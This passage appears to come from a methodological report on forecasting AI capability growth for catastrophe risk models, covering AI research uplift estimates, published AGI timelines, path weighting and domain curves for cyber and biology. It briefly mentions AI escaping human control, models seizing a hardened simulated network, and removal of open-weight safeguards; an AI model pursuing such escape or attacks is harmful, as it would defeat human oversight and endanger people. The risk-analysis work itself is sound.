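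Counting output avoids relying on people's perceptions but creates other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that AI coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. As a rough illustration, suppose coding is a third of research and output rises with the amount of code to the power of that share. Eight times the code then doubles output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises only 1.6-fold. If none of it is padding but coding is only a fifth of research, output rises 1.5-fold. Even if every researcher's output did double, that would increase only the labour going into research, so progress would speed up by much less than twofold.

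### A match that proves little

The polls and METR's benchmark estimate seem to support each other. With a labour exponent of 0.25, 12 times the labour gives about 1.9 times the research output (12^0.25 ≈ 1.9), which matches the rise in AECI, now 1.9 times as fast as before.

The match is weak evidence because the calculation takes a fourth root, which brings very different poll results close together. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3, so it would have matched any poll result from about 3-fold (1.3⁴) to 81-fold (3⁴), which includes almost every plausible answer.

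The exponent is also a guess. At 0.1, a 12-fold gain in labour gives 1.3 times the research output, and at 0.35 it gives 2.4 times. Research output and the progress multiplier also measure different things. Higher research output speeds up only algorithmic progress, which makes up about 63% of the growth of effective compute in the research model, so a 1.9-fold increase speeds up total growth by a factor of about 1.5. This happens to be close to the progress multiplier of 1.6 in the table, but that number depends on METR's guess of 80%.

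If the 12-fold figure is taken literally as a multiplier on labour, the simplest model also implies that AI does 92% of all research tasks. But METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, with only "signs of life" from fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Assistance can produce large gains without fully automating any task, but the simple model's formula doesn't cover that case, so there is no reason to apply it to the poll result.

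### The present multiplier, and whether it is rising

The evidence supports a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.1 for Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks in late 2026, with a central value of 1.6. This assumes that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and its 80% AI share are correct. For the industry, 1.1 to 1.3 is easier to defend, because progress at the public frontier has barely sped up and METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. A multiplier of 3 requires both the top of METR's range and an AI share of 100%, and none of the evidence supports a multiplier near 12.

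A modeller should not apply these multipliers to the four-month doubling time, which already includes whatever help AI gave.

A multiplier of 1.6 is compatible with very different amounts of future progress. Suppose a company's score used to rise 15 points a year, then rose 30 points in the year to October 2026. The table shows the total gain since October 2025 if the extra 15 points were a one-time jump, if the rate has doubled permanently, and if the rate keeps doubling every year.

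| Date | Single jump | Rate doubled once | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| October 2027 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| October 2028 | 60 | 90 | 210 |

Only the last column shows an accelerated path. A rate that doubles once and then stays constant is steady scaling at a higher speed, even if AI caused the doubling.

The unreleased models continued the faster trend after Mythos, which makes a single jump less likely, but they provide little evidence about whether the rate is still rising. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in earlier data, it compared straight lines, lines with one break, and several curves that keep getting steeper. With only a year of data after the break, a line with one break and a steepening curve can fit almost equally well.

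METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the details. Even without a bottleneck, progress could continue at the faster rate without speeding up further.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, though compute could still become the limit later. The speed-up rules out those claims only if AI caused most of it. It is also a poorer test of them if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than before, and METR's public statement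 rules out faster growth only in training compute.

In the research model, another doubling also looks hard to get from labour alone, because with an exponent of 0.25 it takes 16 times as much labour. If Anthropic really had 12 times its unaided labour in October 2026, it would need 192 times, and in the simplest model AI's share of the tasks would have to rise from 92% to 99.5%. Better research taste could make the next doubling easier, but none of the trials has measured it.

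## What forecasters and published scenarios expect

Published forecasts of when AI will match or beat people at most work range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they also define the milestone differently and attach different conditions to it. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which moved its forecast sharply after METR's report on Anthropic.

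### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because the milestone could easily come many years later and could hardly come much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Newspapers later reported that the group had delayed its timeline. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this coverage contained substantial errors.

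In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift to make three separate estimates of when the Automated Coder will arrive. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The three authors prefer the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, would move the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 would move it to May 2029.

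Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues (2026) all think the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to a post quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The six also give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), one better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, arrives before 2028. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August figure for the same event was 23%.

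METR's report was their biggest reason for the change. They calculate from it that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This is consistent with the previous section's multiplier of 1.6, which is measured against today's pace without AI rather than the historical level. In August, the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings.

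The update uses several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only explosion happens | during 2027 |
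| Productivity gains that employees report | mid-2028 |

February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. It comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model three months earlier, so it may reflect the model's most extreme settings more than real AI progress. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and would have to match the best researchers within about five months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on checkable tests of taste. But METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

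The straight-line extrapolation has a firmer basis because it needs only the recent pace of progress, not an estimate of AI's share in it. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the public can see the curve behind METR's 1.9 but has to trust METR's reading of redacted material for the 80% and the 1.7.

### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the institute asked how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median year of 2047. Since the first survey, the share of experts who think AI will most likely be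 the "technology of the century" has risen from 38% to 53%.

The AI Futures Project points out that the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed greatly when the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. In December 2025, combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

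| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI academics | AGI, two definitions | medians of 2047 and 2116 | science continues without major disruption |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion | median 2028 | none stated |
| April–May 2026 | expert panel | AGI | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | superforecasters | AGI | median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
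| July 2026 | Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | none |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | none |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 | progress as fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | progress as fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, all six authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
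| November 2026 | AI Futures Project, all six authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% in 2027 | none stated |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The gap scale, on which the median professional is 0 and the best human is 1, helps to separate different definitions from different expectations.

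| Milestone | Approximate gap score | Range of work | Automation fraction f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | up to 1 | coding at an AI company | near 1 for coding, lower for all research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 1 | AI research | near 1 |
| Expert panel's AGI | 0.4 | every mainly non-physical occupation | probably near 1 |
| TED-AI | 1 | virtually all cognitive work | near 1 |
| Superintelligence | 3 | virtually all cognitive work | near 1 |

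The score of 0.4 comes from the panel's definition, which requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. On a bell curve, that professional is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and the best of 1,000 professionals is about 3.2 above it, so the score is 1.28/3.2.

The scores for the first two milestones depend on which definition the modeller uses. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* required a superhuman coder or researcher to do the job of the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, which gives a score of 1. The newer definitions are based on a company's choice between AI without people and people without AI. Speed and the number of copies affect that choice, so an AI could qualify with a lower score. A mixed team might still do better than AI alone, in which case f has not quite reached 1.

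The range in the academic survey clearly depends on definitions. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of every occupation. The two milestones are logically close, so some of the gap probably comes from how respondents react to the wording.

However, the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI about 20 years before the expert panel expects AGI, even though TED-AI is defined as requiring a higher level of ability. The panel is forecasting when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives, but hardly two decades. Most of the difference must therefore be real disagreement about the pace of progress.

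The exact definition of a milestone also matters less to someone who expects strong feedback, because if AI that automates research soon produces AI that can do everything else, all the milestones arrive close together. On a steady-scaling path they can be many years apart, so the modeller has to be much more careful about which one a forecast describes.

### Three trajectories to 2030

The Government Office for Science describes three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030.

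| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and other checkable work | tasks that take an experienced person days | tasks that take a month or longer | goals over any length of time |
| Other cognitive work | worse than skilled people at strategy, negotiation and open-ended tasks | as good as an average person at most tasks | better than experts at virtually all tasks |
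| AI research | faster with AI, but not fully automated | largely automated, with diminishing returns | automated, with rapid self-improvement |
| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

All three trajectories exceed human level in software and cybersecurity. Only Take-Off also exceeds it overall, with a general gap score above 1, but its description doesn't specify how far above. An average person is probably below the median professional, so the middle trajectory has a general score of about 0 or less. Likewise, only the fastest of the four OECD scenarios described earlier exceeds human level overall. Neither set therefore offers much help to a modeller who needs AI at "2 to 5 times human level".

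The slow trajectory already looks too slow for software. It has AI completing tasks of several days in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra had a benchmark horizon of about a work week in September 2026. Astra would need two more doublings to reach a month's work (about 160 hours), or eight months at the recent pace and 14 months at the long-run pace. On real work, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours that doubles every five months reaches 160 hours in May 2029. Steady scaling therefore reaches the middle trajectory's software level before 2030 even after correcting for real work, but this is little evidence of when it would reach that trajectory's social skills or reliability.

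Part of the reason may be the office's evidence. Its report, from June 2026, says that horizons double about every seven months, the rate that underpredicted that year. It also cites a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in under two years, which would mean a doubling about every three months. (GPT-4 reached 4 minutes a year earlier than the office says, which makes it 4.7 months.)

### Which forecasts came true

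By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It thought the scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 and about Chinese models being some months behind, but wrong about the public's attention to AI, the consolidation of China's AI projects and the security of American developers. The forecasters graded their own predictions and dropped some older ones from the evaluation, so an outside grader might reach a different figure.

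An average can also hide large differences between measures. Second Thoughts objected to an earlier overall grade of 65% because AI's boost to software research was at only 17% of its predicted value, while benchmark scores and data centre construction pulled the average up. One of the graders replied that revenue, another real-world measure, had since passed the scenario's prediction. In November, AI's boost to software research went from the weakest measure to the strongest. According to 凤凰网, the scenario has AI speeding up progress 1.7-fold in about April 2027, so METR's estimate would put reality five months ahead of it. Such a large reversal within three months probably reflects better information about Anthropic as well as faster progress.

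A larger group of forecasters has a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
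| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", but it did. The errors on cybersecurity and weapons matter most for a catastrophe model. In both cases, some forecasters had expected developers to avoid reporting dangerous capabilities.

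The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. We therefore can't use accuracy on benchmark forecasts a year ahead to decide whose AGI date to trust. People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for real work.

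The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, described earlier, was also too low. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The new guess may be too high. If Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in early September, a four-month doubling time gives about 80 hours at the end of December. Cotra also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%.

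Other expectations proved too aggressive. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours, and no model METR measured passed eight hours until Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a deadline that is close but has not passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

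### Using forecasts as evidence

Several forecasts can share one source. Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three of his methods for dating the Automated Coder, though he was struck in August that they gave nearly the same answer "independently". The authors concede that they may unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. After METR's report, many forecasters moved their dates at once without each having found new evidence. thezvi thinks many of them were belatedly reacting to what the companies had already said. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world.

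A formula shows how little such agreement adds. If n forecasts have errors of the same size and a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts (5/4.2). The true correlation is unknown, but forecasts that rely on METR's horizons or its Anthropic report should go into the model as one group. A modeller who has already used METR's report to set the curve's progress multiplier can't also cite the November forecasts as separate support for an accelerated path.

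The second rule is to keep each forecast's conditions attached to it. The expert panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's conditions also make its forecast earlier than an unconditional one would be. For example, if the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

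The 20% isn't necessarily the effect of a slowdown, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes what will happen if an event occurs from what the event will cause. Governments are most likely to slow AI down when it is already advancing alarmingly fast, so the chance of superhuman researchers could be high given a slowdown, even if the slowdown reduces it.

Past errors are a reason to widen a forecast more than to shift it. If progress runs at 70% to 90% of the expected pace, a milestone forecast for 12 months away takes 13 to 17 months. Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too slow. If horizons grew steadily between Opus 4.6 and Astra, AI reached the 24-hour horizon she forecast in about June, less than five months after she predicted it would take almost a year. The same error would turn 12 months into five. Two records are too few for a proper error range, but 5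 to 17 months is a better input than exactly 12. Errors on forecasts ten years ahead could be much larger, and nobody has a track record of forecasting systems like today's that far ahead.

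## Choosing between the curves

Nobody can know whether AI will follow the steady-scaling path or the accelerated one, so the choice of curve has to depend on the model's purpose. An estimate of expected harm needs both paths, with a probability for each. A stress test can use the accelerated path alone. A comparison of policies needs separate results for each path.

Touzet and colleagues reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines estimates of overall risk with fixed requirements for specified situations. A stress test is one such requirement. If a laboratory needs three years to secure its computers and the accelerated path reaches the danger threshold in two, its plan fails the test, however unlikely that path is. A slow path can be the harder test for a plan that relies on short-lived emergency measures, which may not last through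 the longer period when moderately dangerous systems exist.

A single weighted total can hide why one policy scores higher than another. The table uses invented numbers to compare a long safety research programme with an emergency brake, meaning a legal power to halt dangerous training quickly.

| Policy | Risk on the steady path | Risk on the accelerated path | Weighted risk (accelerated path at 20%) |
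|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Research programme | 0.5% | 9% | 2.2% |
| Emergency brake | 1.8% | 5% | 2.4% |

The research programme looks better than the brake in the last column, but the brake looks better once the probability of the accelerated path reaches about 25%. Nobody can estimate that probability to within five percentage points.

### If a level is reached, and when

Some scenarios begin by assuming AI at "2 to 5 times human level". Once the modeller has defined that level, they can estimate the resulting harm without a capability curve. The estimated chance of harm is conditional on AI reaching that level. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used this design to collect expert estimates of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if AI had certain capabilities.

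American terrorism insurance works similarly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official request that insurers estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers can answer without deciding how likely the attack is.

The probability of a catastrophe by a given date also depends on the chance that AI reaches the required capability level by then. Suppose the accelerated curve has a 20% probability of being correct and gives AI a 70% chance of reaching that level by 2030, while the steady curve has an 80% probability and gives a 5% chance. The overall chance is 18% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%). If a catastrophe follows by 2030 in 10% of the cases where AI reaches the level, the probability of catastrophe is 1.8%. A modeller who picks the accelerated curve because the scenario has to happen by 2030, and then reports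 10%, overstates the risk more than fivefold.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend that scenario writers work independently of the people who assign probabilities. For a capability curve, that means setting the paths and their weights before anyone writes the story.

Counting scenarios can't replace this step, because the share of scenarios that include an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* started from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. They left out futures in which powerful models are freely downloadable but no large-scale misuse occurs, because those futures matter less for policy, not because they are unlikely. That is reasonable when preparing for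 decisions, but it raises the share of scenarios that include misuse, however likely misuse is.

The date matters even in a conditional scenario. In the example above, the accelerated path accounts for 14 of the 18 percentage points, so if AI reaches the level by 2030, there is a 78% chance that the world is on that path. A scenario set in 2030 should therefore assume that governments and companies had little time to prepare, an assumption that the same level of AI in 2040 would not justify.

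### Why an average curve hides the danger

Combining the paths into one middle curve can misstate the risk. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 work-years and carries a hazard of 2% a year from then on. The steady path has an 80% probability and reaches only 10 work-years by the end of 2035. The accelerated path has a 20% probability, crosses the threshold at the start of 2031, grows tenfold a year for three years and levels off at 100,000 work-years.

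| Method | Crossing date | Probability of catastrophe by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the risk on each path, then weight the results | January 2031, on the accelerated path only | 1.9% |
| Average the horizons in work-years | about September 2031 | about 8% |
| Average the logarithms of the horizons | never | 0% |

On the accelerated path, five years of exposure give a risk of 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), and 20% of that is 1.9%. Averaging the curves in work-years gives a result that is far too high because the accelerated path's huge values dominate, so an unlikely crossing becomes certain in the model. Averaging their logarithms gives a curve that peaks at 63 work-years and never crosses the threshold, which removes the risk from the model.

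Neither average describes a future that the modeller expects. Weighting the results avoids the problem because it uses only the date when each path crosses the threshold, which doesn't depend on the unit. The modeller should still report the 9.6% and the zero alongside the total, since a total of 1.9% could also come from a small risk on both paths.

### Setting the weights

Published estimates make 10% to 40% a rough but defensible starting range for the probability of the accelerated path. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project gives a 38% chance of self-improvement through research taste, though these are different events.

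Past forecasting results support giving steady scaling most of the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in its existential risk tournament failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. AI capability changes quickly, so this evidence doesn't justify giving the accelerated path a weight near zero.

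Expert surveys can help if the modeller keeps the experts' full ranges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variance in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Using only each expert's best guess would therefore discard about half the variance and make the standard deviation about 30% too small.

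The average expert on the same panel predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and 28% that it had been "slow". These are predicted shares of a vote, so they shouldn't be used as weights for the curves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that, in the same way, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the votes isn't a 55% chance of winning. The institute has since corrected its wording. Metaculus and FLI built risk forecasts around four scenarios for 2030, but these also call for caution because only five or six people answered each question on average.

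### Speed and safeguards

The accelerated path brings the dangerous date forward and shortens the time between the first warning and the danger, so a modeller can't draw the capability curve and the growth of safeguards independently.

Suppose AI causes alarm when its time horizon in some dangerous skill reaches one hour, and becomes dangerous at 16 hours, four doublings later. Defenders start building safeguards at the alarm and need 24 months. If the horizon doubles every eight months, they have 32 months and finish early. If it doubles every four months, they have 16 months and finish eight months late. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 6% a year without the safeguards and 1% with them. Over the first two years after AI becomes dangerous, the total risk is about 2% on the slower path and 5% on the faster one, even though the capability threshold is the same.

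Safeguards are improving: the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But safeguards are reliable only on models the developer controls, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), open-weight models trailed the leading ones in cyber skills by about 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. This lag is how long defenders have before a skill spreads beyond the developers' control.

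In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises risk because society has less time to adapt. Respondents forecast harms under different speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

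| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all global catastrophic risk | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute's summary gives no figures for moderate progress. A modeller who needs one could use the geometric mean of the other two (2.2% for 2050) as a placeholder.

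Rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe about twelvefold by 2030 and fivefold by 2050, but raises cybercrime losses by only about 50%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for the largest harms, while for smaller ones it matters less than how many people use AI and how well others defend themselves. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, with even odds that it happens by 2035 if it happens at all. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035, without any assumption about the speed of progress.

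If the risk in the catastrophe forecasts accumulates evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.3% by 2035 with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. The total is 0.5% if rapid progress has a weight of 10% and 1% if it has a weight of 40%, so the choice among defensible weights changes the total by only a factor of two.

The underlying percentages could be wrong by much more than that. *A major flaw* describes an earlier survey by the same institute that asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples of other rare events. Figures like 0.08% may be just as sensitive to wording.

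Policies can also change the risk a great deal on a given path. In a survey that MIT Sloan describes, AI experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trajectories, but only five if people took reasonable and cost-effective precautions. (That survey used a lower bar for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths.)

### When one curve isn't enough

A modeller should replace the general curve with a curve for a single skill when the harm depends mainly on that skill, tests measure it directly, and the two curves reach the threshold at dates that differ by more than their uncertainty. Scenarios in which AI escapes human control usually need many skills at once, so a general curve suits them better.

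Cyberattack has the best-measured curve of its own. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one of the earlier models gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

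The recent levels are less certain because only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them. To keep the results comparable over time, AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

An attacker doesn't have to accept such a limit. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Lyptus Research measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. When Lyptus raised one model's budget from two to ten million tokens, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the measured rate. A cyber curve therefore has to specify the attacker's token budget.

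The February estimate alone gave little reason for a separate curve. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, so after five doublings the two curves would be less than three months apart. The case for one grew stronger in December 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

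The result surprised AISI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026) adds that AISI raised its cyber forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

The test was easier than a real attack. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off some Windows protections, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A jump from no successes to all successes also doesn't give a doubling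 time. It justifies raising the cyber curve's level in late 2026, but justifying a steeper slope would require results from several models on the same network.

Biology needs a separate curve because its tests use a different unit. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. This ratio can't keep doubling. If 15% of people succeeded without AI and 75% with it, even a perfect AI could raise the success rate by only a third, to 100%. A biology curve on any fixed test therefore has to flatten, and measuring later progress requires harder tests.

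Persuasion has a similar ceiling because it is naturally measured by the share of people who change their minds. AI research also needs its own curve, because on the accelerated path it drives the growth of all the other capabilities.

Separate curves are still not independent, because the capabilities depend on the same chips, methods and models. Suppose cyber and biological capability each have a 20% chance of crossing a threshold. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one crosses would be 36%, and the chance that both do would be 4%. If they always crossed together, both chances would be 20%. In each run, the modeller should therefore first choose a path and then draw every capability's curve from it.

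### Pauses as a branch

Governments and developers may also slow AI on purpose. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the survey's definition because both models were already public.

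Restricting a release and pausing training need different branches. A training pause flattens the capability curve. A release restriction makes misuse less likely, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one, so capability inside the company keeps rising, along with any risk of losing control there.

A pause of a few weeks delays later dates by at most that long, which is too little to need a branch. A year-long pause prevents three doublings at the four-month rate. If researchers keep improving algorithms and recover half of that progress as soon as training resumes, AI reaches later thresholds only six months late. Its horizon also jumps almost threefold at the restart, which brings back some of the danger of training a much stronger system all at once.

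*OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the British prime minister said AI had reached a "tipping point" and hoped for a global agreement. Fast progress makes such a response more likely, so a modeller might put the chance of a long pause at 40% on the accelerated path and 10% on the steady one. Using the same chance for both would overstate the danger of the accelerated path and understate that of the steady path.

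### When to change the weights

New evidence should change the weights according to how much better one path predicted it:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence on the accelerated path) / P(evidence on the steady path)

If the accelerated path has a probability of 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely on that path raises the odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

Many impressive results barely change these odds. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert forecast that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond that, which would take less than six months if the doubling time is four months and about ten months if it is seven. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the experts' forecast will have been too slow, but the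 result will fit both the steady and the accelerated path.

The triggers below are more useful. Their thresholds are judgments, and a modeller should fix them before seeing the results.

| Observation | Threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the best Epoch Capabilities Index score | above 22 points without faster growth in compute | more weight on the accelerated path |
| The same rise | below 10 points | more weight on the slower steady variants |
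| Outside assessment of a developer other than Anthropic | progress multiplier of at least 1.5 | more weight on the accelerated path |
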